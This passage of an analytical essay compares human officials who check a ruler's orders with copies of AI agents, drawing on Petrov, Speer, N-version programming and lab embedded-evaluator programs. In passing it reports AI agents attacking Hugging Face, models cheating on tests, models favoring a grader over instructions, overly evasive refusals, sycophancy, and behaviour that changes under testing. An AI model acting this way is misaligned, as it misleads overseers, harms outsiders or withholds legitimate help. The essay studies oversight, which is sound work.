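Soviet managers' disobedience was also useful, which makes it harder to say what the ruler would gain by eliminating it. Factories regularly didn't receive the materials their plans assumed, so managers kept hidden stocks, traded favors and paid suppliers more than the official price. All of this was illegal, but much of it kept factories running. Harrison and Kim found that managers who obtained extra money this way spent it on the factory surprisingly often instead of keeping it. They argue that this partly explains how the Soviet economy grew quickly for decades despite widespread corruption. By their account, planners set easier targets in the 1970s, managers kept more of the money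 for themselves, and growth slowed.

AI agents might also improvise when a plan doesn't work, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. That incident gives operators good reason to train their agents not to make private arrangements, but agents trained this way may carry out a bad plan exactly as written. Such agents would have met Khrushchev's meat target by slaughtering the breeding herds. If they were also honest, they might first have told him how few animals would be left, and he would have had to decide whether to believe them or Larionov.

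## How human intermediaries catch a superior's error, and when they fail

Larionov made Khrushchev's mistake worse, but an official in his position can also stop a mistake. Suppose the ruler, worried about theft, orders every factory to lock its exits during working hours. The order goes through a ministry and a regional office before it reaches the inspectors who must enforce it. All these intermediaries have several ways to keep a bad order from doing harm.

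An official may know facts that the ruler lacks. For example, a night watchman may have told an inspector that one factory stores solvents beside the only door that will stay open. An AI inspector can read far more records than a human one, but it won't learn about the solvents if no record mentions them.

An official may also judge by a different standard than his ruler. Officials learned from parents, teachers and sometimes other professions before serving this ruler. An inspector who used to be a firefighter won't think of an exit mainly as a way out for thieves, because he knows people need it in a fire. Copies of an AI model have read about firefighters too, but the same training determined how much weight they all give to what they read.

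An official who thinks an order is wrong can argue against it. AI agents can too, perhaps more clearly, though copies of one model will tend to raise the same objection or all miss it. An official can also delay or refuse, for example by asking for clarification, losing the file or resigning. The ruler can dismiss him but must then find someone willing to do the job. If an AI agent refuses, the ruler may be able to change its instructions the same day.

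An official can have some of these powers without the others. OpenAI's testers had doubts about the flattering version of ChatGPT and said so, but they had no power to block its release.

### How much a chain of officials lets through

Suppose each official who handles the ruler's orders has a 10% chance of blocking a bad order and a 2% chance of mistakenly blocking a good one. A single official would let 90% of bad orders pass. But if 10 officials decide independently and any of them can stop an order, only $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of bad orders pass, along with 82% of good ones. With 30 officials, 4% of bad orders and 55% of good ones pass.

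Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared this kind of chain with a more decentralized arrangement. In their model, reviewers sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. A hierarchy carries out a project only if two reviewers both accept it. In a polyarchy, which resembles a market, a project that one firm rejects can go to another, so it needs only one acceptance. If each reviewer accepts a project with probability $p$, and their errors are independent, the project's chances are

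$$f_{\text{hierarchy}}=p^2,\qquad f_{\text{polyarchy}}=1-(1-p)^2=p^2+2p(1-p).$$

For example, if each reviewer accepts 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, the hierarchy accepts 64% of the good projects and 9% of the bad, while the polyarchy accepts 96% of the good and 51% of the bad.

The difference, $2p(1-p)$, is the probability that the two reviewers disagree. A polyarchy accepts every project with mixed reviews and a hierarchy rejects them all, so which system is better depends on whether those projects are worth accepting. In the example, 32% of good projects and 42% of bad ones get mixed reviews. If good and bad projects are equally common and the stakes are equal, rejecting the projects with mixed reviews is better. Projects in this model go up to superiors for approval, while the ruler's orders go down, but Sah and Stiglitz note that the result is the same if every reviewer has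 a veto.

Vetoes can do more harm than good. In the example with the ruler's orders, an additional official blocks 10% of the bad orders that reach him and 2% of the good ones. Adding him helps only if the bad orders reaching him would do, in total, more than a fifth as much harm as the good ones would do good. If one order in 10 is bad and a bad order does as much harm as a good one does good, the ruler is better off with no officials who can block orders. If a bad order does 20 times as much harm, the best number of officials is 29. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, examine this trade-off more generally, including the cost of the reviews.

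Reviewers may also become less strict when they know that others will check the same project. Sah and Stiglitz found that reviewers who set their own standards to maximize the organization's profit accept projects more readily in a hierarchy than in a polyarchy. This makes sense if the other reviewers do check. But if each of the 10 officials relies on the other nine and blocks only 3% of bad orders instead of 10%, 74% of bad orders pass.

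All these figures are for officials whose errors are independent. Suppose the officials attended the same school, where they learned that locked doors are harmless. For four out of five bad orders, none of them notices anything wrong. For the remaining fifth, each has a 50% chance of blocking the order. Each official still blocks 10% of bad orders on average, but the chain as a whole blocks far fewer than it would if their errors were independent.

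| Officials | Bad orders that pass if officials are independent | Bad orders that pass with the shared belief | Good orders that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 98% |
| 10 | 35% | 80% | 82% |
| 30 | 4% | 80% | 55% |

The last column is based on the assumption that the officials still make independent mistakes about good orders. If so, adding officials who share the belief blocks more and more good orders but stops almost no more bad ones.

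Ten copies of an AI model that always made the same decision would be equivalent to one official. If the model judged no better than any one of the 10 independent officials, 90% of bad orders would pass. But a model that blocked 65% of bad orders and 2% of good ones would stop as many bad orders as the 10 officials together, and far fewer good ones. Better judgment can therefore make up for the lack of independence, at least on the kinds of order the model judges well.

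### Petrov and the five missiles

On September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command center for Oko, a Soviet satellite system that watched for nuclear attacks. Shortly after midnight, the system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month, killing 269 people, and tensions were high. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, Petrov had orders to pass such warnings up the chain of command. He judged this one a false alarm. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* reports that he is credited with preventing a mistaken retaliation that could have led to large-scale nuclear war.

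Petrov later said his main reason was that an American attack would have begun with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite technology. Ground-based radar, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*.

His first reason works even if the satellites are fairly reliable, because it combines their missile count with his own knowledge of what a real attack would look like. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alarms are 10 times as likely to be false as real. If half of false alarms show about five missiles but only one real attack in 100 would, then seeing about five missiles raises the odds that the alarm is false from 10:1 to 500:1.

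Petrov corrected a faulty signal and did not have to challenge anyone's convictions. His superiors did not want to start a war over a satellite malfunction, so they would presumably have agreed with him if they had known the facts. An inspector who objects to locking the exits has a harder task, because the ruler has already considered the matter and believes they should be locked.

We also can't infer from one case how often people catch such errors. Petrov is famous because he was right. His superiors might have doubted a five-missile attack too. "Foreigners tend to exaggerate my heroism," he said in a 2004 interview that Russia Matters quotes.

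An AI agent in Petrov's position could have reasoned about the barrage as he did, but its response would have depended on its training. If its trainers had graded it on drills in which every alarm was real, it might have learned to pass on every alarm. If they had rewarded it for finding the satellites' mistakes, it might have done better than most duty officers.

### The demolition order of March 1945

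On March 18, 1945, as Allied troops were crossing the Rhine, the German armaments minister, Albert Speer, sent Hitler a memorandum saying that the German economy could last at most another four to eight weeks. Speer urged him to do everything possible to help the population survive. Hitler replied that there was no need to worry about the population's survival, according to The National WWII Museum's *Sealing the Third Reich's Downfall*.

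The next day, Hitler ordered the destruction of all transport, communications, industrial and supply installations in Germany that the enemy might use. *Hitler's Order of March 19, 1945*, reproduced by German History in Documents and Images, assigned the destruction of military targets to the army and that of industry and supplies to the Gauleiters, the Nazi Party's regional leaders. Hitler also declared contrary orders void, which suggests that he expected some.

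Speer protested again in a letter dated March 29, calling the demolitions "a step so destructive of the nation". Around the same time, he persuaded Hitler to give him sole authority to carry out the demolition order. According to Deutschlandmuseum's *Hitler's "Nero Order"*, Hitler realized Speer would almost certainly obstruct the order, and many commanders ignored it.

Ordinary people resisted too. Kershaw (2011), in *Das Ende*, describes groups, often with women in leading roles, that tried to save their home towns despite the terror. The lucky ones had the support of the mayor or another official, and perhaps of the local military commander. The outcome depended largely on who held these posts and on whether SS or army units that punished supposed defeatists were nearby.

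Speer used all the powers of an intermediary. He knew how little production remained, and in this case he cared more than Hitler did about how Germans would live after the defeat. He argued against the demolitions twice but did not persuade Hitler to give up the idea, and he could obstruct the work only because Hitler put him in charge of it.

Speer had authority over the whole country, whereas a mayor could save only his own town. Suppose 1,000 mayors are each ordered to blow up one bridge, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. About 100 bridges will survive. If copies of one AI model receive the order instead and all make the same decision, with a 10% chance of refusing, the average is still 100, but there is a 90% chance that no bridge survives.

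This is weak evidence that officials restrain a ruler who is firmly in power. Kershaw, quoted by the museum, calls the failure to carry out the order "the first obvious sign that Hitler's authority was beginning to wane". With defeat weeks away, local officials, many of whom had carried out his orders for years, had good reason to think about living in the ruins and less reason to fear punishment from Berlin.

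Speer had been heavily involved in exploiting slave labor, for which he received 20 years in prison. The Past's *How Albert Speer fooled the world* describes how he embellished his myth after his release, so his account of his motives deserves caution. Even if it is accurate, he resisted Hitler on behalf of Germans after helping him do terrible things to others.

### Why subordinates tell superiors what they think

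Officials also need to tell the ruler the truth before he decides, but the way he rewards them can discourage this. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows that workers have an incentive to conform to a supervisor's opinion when he evaluates them subjectively. This is true even if the supervisor doesn't enjoy flattery and uses the evaluations only to motivate effort.

*Why Yes Men*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives a plain version of the model. A boss wants to estimate a number and has a rough guess. A worker can study the question and make a better estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can judge the worker's effort only by how close the report comes to his guess. A worker who has studied carefully will usually be closer than one who made up a number, but a worker can also get close by finding out what the boss thinks.

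Suppose an inspector estimates a factory's danger with a typical error of $\sigma_i=3$ points, while the ruler's own guess has a typical error of $\sigma_r=10$. The inspector has also heard what the ruler thinks, accurate to within about $\sigma_h=5$ points. If the ruler pays him for coming close to that guess, and all errors follow bell curves, his best report is a weighted average of what he found and what he heard. With no other information about the factory, the weight on what he heard is

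$$w=\frac{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_r^2+\sigma_h^2}=\frac{9+100}{9+100+25}\approx 0.81.$$

The inspector gives the rumor so much weight because he can use it to predict the ruler's guess to within five points, whereas his own finding predicts it only to within about 10. If he finds that the danger is 80 and hears that the ruler believes it is 20, he reports 31. Someone who knew both the inspector's finding and the ruler's guess of 20, and wanted only the best estimate, would say 75.

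The ruler can't easily undo the distortion, because he doesn't know exactly what the inspector has heard. Even if he knows the formula, he can work out the inspector's finding only to within about 22 points. His own guess was already more accurate than that, so he learns almost nothing from the inspection he paid for.

Prendergast finds that firms may do best to keep their workers honest by giving up such incentive pay, even though this weakens the incentive to work. The tendency to conform also makes centralized decisions more likely. But Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, argue that a suitably designed contract can make a worker both exert effort and report truthfully.

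In the model, the boss should hide his opinion for as long as possible, but Hanson objects that real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. He suggests that they want to display dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by how well their subordinates agree with them. If he is right, some bosses reward conformity because they benefit from it, and they wouldn't want a better contract.

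The ruler's AI inspectors can have the same problem without wanting money or promotion. Their reward model predicts which report the ruler would prefer, so training rewards them for matching his opinion. He also can't hide that opinion until they finish their work, because they already learned it from his comparisons during training.

### Why a dictator may prefer a less able official

A ruler who fears a coup may avoid hiring the people most likely to notice his mistakes. *Dictators and Their Viziers*, by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, examines the trade-off between loyalty and competence under nondemocratic rule. In their account, a competent vizier, or chief adviser, is both more useful to the dictator and more dangerous, because he can better judge when a plot against the dictator will succeed.

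Suppose the dictator is strong half the time, when a plot has a 10% chance of success, and weak the other half, when it has a 70% chance. A vizier gains 100 if he joins a plot that succeeds and loses 100 if it fails. If he can't tell whether the dictator is strong or weak, he sees an average chance of 40% and expects to lose 20 by joining, so he stays loyal. A more perceptive vizier can wait until the dictator is weak, when he expects to gain 40 by joining. As this invented example shows, ignorance can keep an official loyal even if he has no affection for the dictator.

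Egorov and Sonin's theory doesn't show how often this happens. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin called it a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise forecasts. Dictators also need some competent officials, and Petrov and Speer both held important posts.

If a dictator does choose his officials this way, they will be poor at spotting his errors, and they will tend to be poor at it in the same way. *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) presents a related model in which the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is more centralized. An able ruler appoints able people throughout the system, while an incompetent ruler, who most needs someone to correct him, appoints incompetent people.

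AI agents could help here. If the ruler were confident that they would never join a plot, he would have no reason to prefer less capable ones. He could then have an excellent adviser who told him about the locked exits, as long as the training that made it loyal didn't also make it agree with him.

### Independent programmers with the same mistakes

Even people with no superior to please often make the same mistakes. Engineers had proposed writing several versions of an important program, running them all, and using the majority's answer. This works best if programs written by different people fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

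Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write a program from the same specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against an incoming missile. The students weren't allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each, before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a separate program that had already passed millions of tests.

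Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have been expected to fail together on about 127 tests, given their individual failure rates. They did so on 1,255, about 10 times as many. Knight and Leveson calculated that this was 100 standard deviations above the expected number. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

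Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision their programs used. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the two cases in which they do. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused these mathematical mistakes.

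Different backgrounds didn't prevent shared failures. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed on the same 325 tests, and the programmer with the most experience in the relevant field made several of the same mistakes as others. When asked which parts of the task had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would do little to reduce the faults that cause such joint failures.

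Supporters of the method attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had described it inaccurately. The experiment covered one fairly small program, and they had claimed only that writing several versions could be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

Their figures support some use of the method. No more than eight of the 27 programs ever failed together, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right on all of the million tests. Correlated errors reduced the benefit of having many programs but didn't eliminate it. This fits Kohli's finding that 10 people were worth between four and six independent judges.

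The students in the experiment had no common opinion to defend, yet they still overlooked the same cases. Inspectors may likewise miss a danger because it is hard to see, even if none of them is afraid to report it. If they also fear the ruler, as many Chinese officials feared Mao during the Great Leap Forward, they have a second reason to make the same errors.

The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that cheap AI-written software has revived interest in the method. If one model writes all the versions, they may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did. The ruler would have the same problem if he asked one model for 27 opinions about an exit.

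### Whether AI agents can learn to object

Some AI agents already report problems with their work. In Vaid's coding experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, and few groups of 84 officials would be that consistent. Early warnings from honest agents also made other agents much less likely to cheat.

But an agent that can write an objection may not raise one. Other models in the same experiments became more likely to cheat, and most of the agents that had spent hours on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. Testing what a model says about its principles isn't enough either, as Jose and Stastny's debating models showed.

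Vaid's result also concerns a fairly easy kind of objection, because Claude reported a broken signal to people who had asked to hear about it. Petrov's superiors would likewise have wanted to know about a malfunctioning satellite. The experiment doesn't show whether the model would object if its principal had examined the faulty test and sincerely believed it was correct. Grok's behavior in May 2025 is slight evidence about that harder case, since its copies kept bringing up "white genocide" even in replies that cast doubt on the claim.

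Even 84 successes out of 84 don't rule out a failure rate of about 3.5% on tasks of the same kind, and they provide very little evidence about other kinds. A model might always report a test that expects the wrong answer but never report a locked exit. If none of its 10,000 copies objects, the ruler may take their silence as 10,000 separate approvals, although none of the copies recognized the danger.

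Copies can be more useful if whether each one objects depends partly on chance. Suppose the ruler sends an order to 10,000 copies, and each has an independent 10% chance of objecting to a bad order and a 2% chance of objecting to a good one. He will receive about 1,000 objections to a bad order and 200 to a good one, so he can easily tell the two kinds of order apart by counting. If he instead let any single copy veto an order, almost none would pass. But counting helps only with dangers the copies can recognize, and only if he is willing to act on the count.

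An agent that objects too readily also causes trouble, as Anthropic's evasive early assistant did. When a human inspector wrongly refuses to approve a safe factory, the owner can ask for another inspector, but if the AI inspectors learned to refuse safe factories of a certain kind, a second copy would probably refuse too.

The inspectors also have to learn what to object to. If the ruler trains them, he may reward them for objecting to forged records and unsafe boilers, but mark their objections to locked exits as mistakes. They will then object often and still overlook the locked exits, which he doesn't believe are dangerous. If he instead buys a model from a company that taught it about fire safety, its copies may warn him about the exits. Their warnings would be a real outside opinion, since the company doesn't share his belief. But they would amount to a single opinion, because every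 copy would miss any danger the company had overlooked.

Officials learn what to object to from many people, including some the ruler has never met. A powerful ruler can change what they learn too, through schools, propaganda and purges, but this takes years, and some people will remember what they learned before. He could retrain the AI inspectors much faster, perhaps soon after their first report about a locked exit.

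## What checks a single principal can add, and what they cost in power

A ruler who can retrain his inspectors after their first unwelcome report may still want to know when he is wrong. He can add several checks without bringing back his old officials. Some mostly reveal that agents are gaming the signal, but to learn that his own judgment is mistaken, he usually has to let someone tell him.

### Checks he can run by himself

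The check that takes the least power from the ruler is to stop training early, before the inspectors have moved far enough to exploit the scorer's flaws. Aouad and colleagues showed that the useful amount of optimization depends on how many reports the ruler has judged. He can therefore set a rough limit in advance. Their ceiling on the possible gain stays the same if his labels are noisy, but they assume he is still more likely to pick the better report. If he always marks down reports of locked exits, that assumption fails, and training makes the inspectors worse at reporting locked exits from the start. Stopping early then limits the damage only because the inspectors keep more of what they knew about fires before he began judging them, and it doesn't give anyone the standing to contradict him.

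He can also keep one evaluator out of training, so that inspectors never learn to please it. There is some evidence that he needs one, from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that joint work with OpenAI showed that models can increasingly favor a grader's preferences over users' instructions, or over the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership, as reinforcement learning progresses. The grader's scores wouldn't reveal the change, but a separate evaluator's might.

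The evaluator has to stay separate. If the ruler trains 20 versions of the inspector and keeps the one the evaluator scores highest, he is optimizing against the evaluator too. Afrin and Shihab proved a bound for repeated attempts under which the evaluator could overrate the winner by an average of up to 2.4 times its typical error. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test.

A separate judge that applies the ruler's standard will approve locked exits, as all the others do. The staff who run it gain the standing to contradict the training team, but they can contradict the ruler only if a bad result blocks a release he wants. OpenAI's testers did not have that power in April 2025.

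### Fires, trial runs and surprise visits

Real outcomes can reveal both kinds of failure. A fire can show that an inspector invented its measurements or that the ruler was wrong about exits. But fatal fires are rare. Suppose 5,000 factories lock their exits and 5,000 don't, and that each year 3 in 10,000 factories with locked exits have a fatal fire, compared with 1 in 10,000 of the others. The ruler can expect 1.5 fatal fires a year in the first group and 0.5 in the second. He would need about eight years of records for the difference to be twice its typical random variation.

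If every factory obeys the principal's order, he has no comparison group. To learn from outcomes, he would have to exempt some factories at random, and so publicly admit that he might be wrong. An evacuation drill would show him in an afternoon whether the exits work, but only if someone already suspected a problem with them.

This check requires giving those who count the dead, such as fire brigades and hospitals, the standing to report a number that embarrasses the ruler. China's 1958 grain harvest was also a real outcome, but the careers of the officials who reported it depended on the figure.

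Staged release means trying a new model or instruction on a small scale first and expanding if nothing goes wrong. If xAI had tried its May 2025 instruction on 1% of conversations, far fewer people would have seen the strange replies, although an employee who bypassed the company's review might have bypassed the trial too. OpenAI did try its flattering model on a small group, and the model passed because those users liked it. A trial reveals a problem only if somebody measures it and it appears before the trial ends. At the fire rates above, a month's trial of locked exits in 100 factories has about a 1 in 400 chance of a fatal fire.

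Trials before release can also begin too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A staged release gives power to the people who can halt the next stage.

Random human audits are faster than waiting for fires. People visit factories chosen by lottery and write down their own verdicts before they see the AI inspector's report. If a fraction $f$ of factories has a fault, and an auditor who visits one of them reports it with probability $d$, the chance that $n$ visits produce at least one report is

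$$1-(1-fd)^n.$$

The table gives the number of visits needed for a 95% chance.

| Share of factories with the fault | If every auditor reports it | If one auditor in ten reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 149 |
| 5% | 59 | 598 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,995 |

These numbers hardly depend on how many factories there are, so a few hundred visits can check an enormous inspectorate. Auditors have no reason to hide invented measurements from the ruler, so the middle column should apply to those. The last column is more realistic for locked exits, because auditors may know his opinion and keep quiet. If a fifth of factories lock their exits, 149 visits would produce about three complaints and 146 reports that mention no problem, and he could easily dismiss the three auditors who complained as cranks. Audits therefore need people who can enter any factory and who lose nothing by disagreeing with him.

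### A system with a different standard

Agreement among judges can't reveal an error they all share, so the ruler might commission a system trained by someone else. The fire brigades, for example, could train one on their own records and their officers' judgments. Like a model from a company that teaches fire safety, it could flag locked exits but would miss whatever its trainers had overlooked. It would also expose some gaming, because a report written to score well with the ruler's scorer wouldn't necessarily score well with the brigades'.

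Adding a second system can reduce the ruler's power when the two systems disagree. If they differ on 3% of 10,000 daily reports, he has 300 disputes a day and time to look into perhaps ten, so his staff must settle the other 290. If he orders them always to follow his own standard, the second system changes nothing in those cases, but if he lets them decide on the evidence, he gives them part of his authority. The fire brigades also need to keep control of the second system's training, because otherwise he could retrain it to agree with him.

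### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

The remaining check is to give outsiders access. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants this because it can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of that information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, but evaluators can examine it and report their conclusions. By October 15, Anthropic had begun giving such access to a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments.

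METR had already contradicted Anthropic in May, when its review (METR, 2026) found that the company's February report on the risks of using AI to automate AI research didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other objections, METR criticized one signal, a survey about model use, as providing little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

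Anthropic and METR later disagreed about a matter of judgment. Anthropic stated in its August risk report that its models had not yet sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* METR spent 11 weeks interviewing staff and examining internal test scores and other data. It estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

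Anthropic let METR publish that disagreement, but without much of the supporting evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details could have helped others speed up too. He also said the assessment began well before the September pledge and is separate from it. The assessment is therefore evidence about what outside reviewers can do with a lot of access, but not about whether the pledge works.

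Even the redacted version let people outside the assessment dispute the company's view. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had not taken part in the assessment or seen the full report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the public text that Anthropic had already crossed a threshold in its safety policy for progress dramatically accelerated by AI. In a filing for its planned share sale that same week, Anthropic had written only that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

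The terms of such reviews vary. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic made no redactions, and the three METR reviewers report that they didn't change any conclusions.

OpenAI's program is narrower than its chief executive promised. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, reviewing the company's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the lab's access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access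 and can ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But it can report which requests OpenAI refused, and its unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Conversations with employees are a particular difficulty. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's terms, which let Apollo publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The rule sensibly protects against rumors, but it could also suppress the most useful remarks. For example, an outsider would have found it hard to prove the vague doubts of the testers who tried the flattering ChatGPT.

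NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that the assessors can't read the company's internal messages. If an employee contacts Apollo without prior approval, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise". He had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz also thinks the program falls short of the pledge, though he is glad it exists and considers the four assessors credible.

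These assessments mostly concern gamed signals and models that depart from their developers' intentions. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will examine whether models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions", while METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. None of this tests whether the intentions are right. If the ruler asked similar auditors whether his inspectors faithfully applied his ten sentences, the auditors could truthfully say yes while the exits stayed locked. METR's disagreement with Anthropic went further because METR assessed the company's conclusion about risk as well as its models.

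Auditors can also depend on the company they audit. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluations, and the two already run a joint business group. Transluce, by contrast, accepts no payment from OpenAI.

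Evaluators who have access and can publish their findings can contradict a company but not overrule it. Transluce can take a dispute to the board's committee, but its published terms don't let it stop a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions. By contrast, California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and dozens of other incidents, and it didn't need the company's permission.

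### Four arguments about autocrats

AI companies need investors, customers and governments to trust them, so they have reasons to tolerate critics. Scholars disagree about how AI would change a ruler's position, and two of their arguments suggest he would understand his country less well.

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI can undermine autocratic regimes by reinforcing their ideologies and fantasies. They think authoritarian countries are probably at least as prone to biased AI as democracies, and that their leaders may not see much of the bias. The locked exits fit this account. Once 10,000 inspectors have passed the factories, the ruler has 10,000 records indicating that his policy is safe, and he can train the next generation of inspectors on them. The essay appeared before ChatGPT, and today's models contain far more information about the world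 than a system built only on the ruler's records, but he can still train them to discount that information.

Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts, in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023), argue that repression spoils the data an autocrat's AI needs. People who fear punishment hide their opinions, and censors delete much of what remains. Suppose 30% of workers are angry in one town and 5% in another, but only 1% in each dare to complain online. A model trained on those complaints can't tell the towns apart, however capable it is. The autocrat might get around this by using records that are harder to falsify, such as absences from work or how many people move away. If he punishes people for being absent or moving away, they will learn to disguise that too.

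The other two arguments suggest that he could manage with fewer people. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) revisit the economist Friedrich Hayek's claim that central planning fails because nobody can gather all the local knowledge it needs. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as the managers of two cafés in a chain. Each decides how much effort to invest, knowing that their share of the proceeds depends on what they control.

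Let $\lambda$ be the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs both cafés together, and let $\alpha$ be the fraction of that effort's ordinary value that the manager could realize alone. Apart from a term that is the same in both cases, a manager's incentive to invest is proportional to

$$\frac{\lambda}{6}\ \text{ if headquarters owns both cafés,}\qquad \frac{1}{6}+\frac{\alpha}{2}\ \text{ if the manager owns one.}$$

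The first is larger if $\lambda>1+3\alpha$. Headquarters always invests more when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership more efficient. For example, if managers could realize a fifth of the value alone, the condition holds when coordination makes their effort more than 1.6 times as productive.

The result reverses if the managers have knowledge they can't pass on. A café is then worth nothing to headquarters without its manager, and managers invest more if they own their cafés. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens this case for decentralization by turning local knowledge into records that can be shared and by letting a central office process more information. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's sales data can now give the executive the advantage.

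Decentralization still makes sense for knowledge that stays in people's heads, like the night watchman's knowledge of the solvents by the door. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model covers information and incentives, but not a headquarters that has all the right records and draws the wrong conclusion because of what it already believes. A ruler could therefore gain the efficiency they describe and still make the same mistake everywhere, such as locking every exit in the country. They also note that centralized economic power can lead to centralized political power.

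*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that anyone who wanted to seize or keep power has needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems that did those jobs and were loyal to one person would remove that need. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent citizens whose labor it no longer taxed.

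All four arguments could be right, and AI could leave a ruler both worse informed and harder to remove. The first two arguments concern how well he understands his country, and the other two concern how many people he needs to govern it.

### Whether costly errors would keep people in office

Human lieutenants are officials with enough authority to block a ruler's orders. A sensible ruler will keep them as a check on correlated errors only if enough of the harm from those errors falls on him, he knows about it, and the protection is worth the danger lieutenants pose to his rule. They also have to be better than the other checks available to him.

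Suppose shared errors do 100 units of damage to the country each year, of which the ruler bears 2, and he values his position at 200 units. Lieutenants would prevent 30% of the damage but raise his yearly risk of losing power by one percentage point. A few critics with no authority would prevent 20% and raise the risk by 0.1 percentage points.

| | Damage he avoids | Cost of the added risk | Net gain to him |
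|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenants with authority | 0.6 | 2.0 | −1.4 |
| Critics without authority | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The country would gain 30 from the lieutenants, but he would rather have the critics. With these invented numbers, lieutenants become his best choice only if he bears more than 18 of the 100 units himself. If the lieutenants could prevent 80% of the damage, that threshold would fall to 3, so the conclusion depends heavily on how much they can prevent. They might not prevent much, since officials often hide bad news or make a superior's mistake worse.

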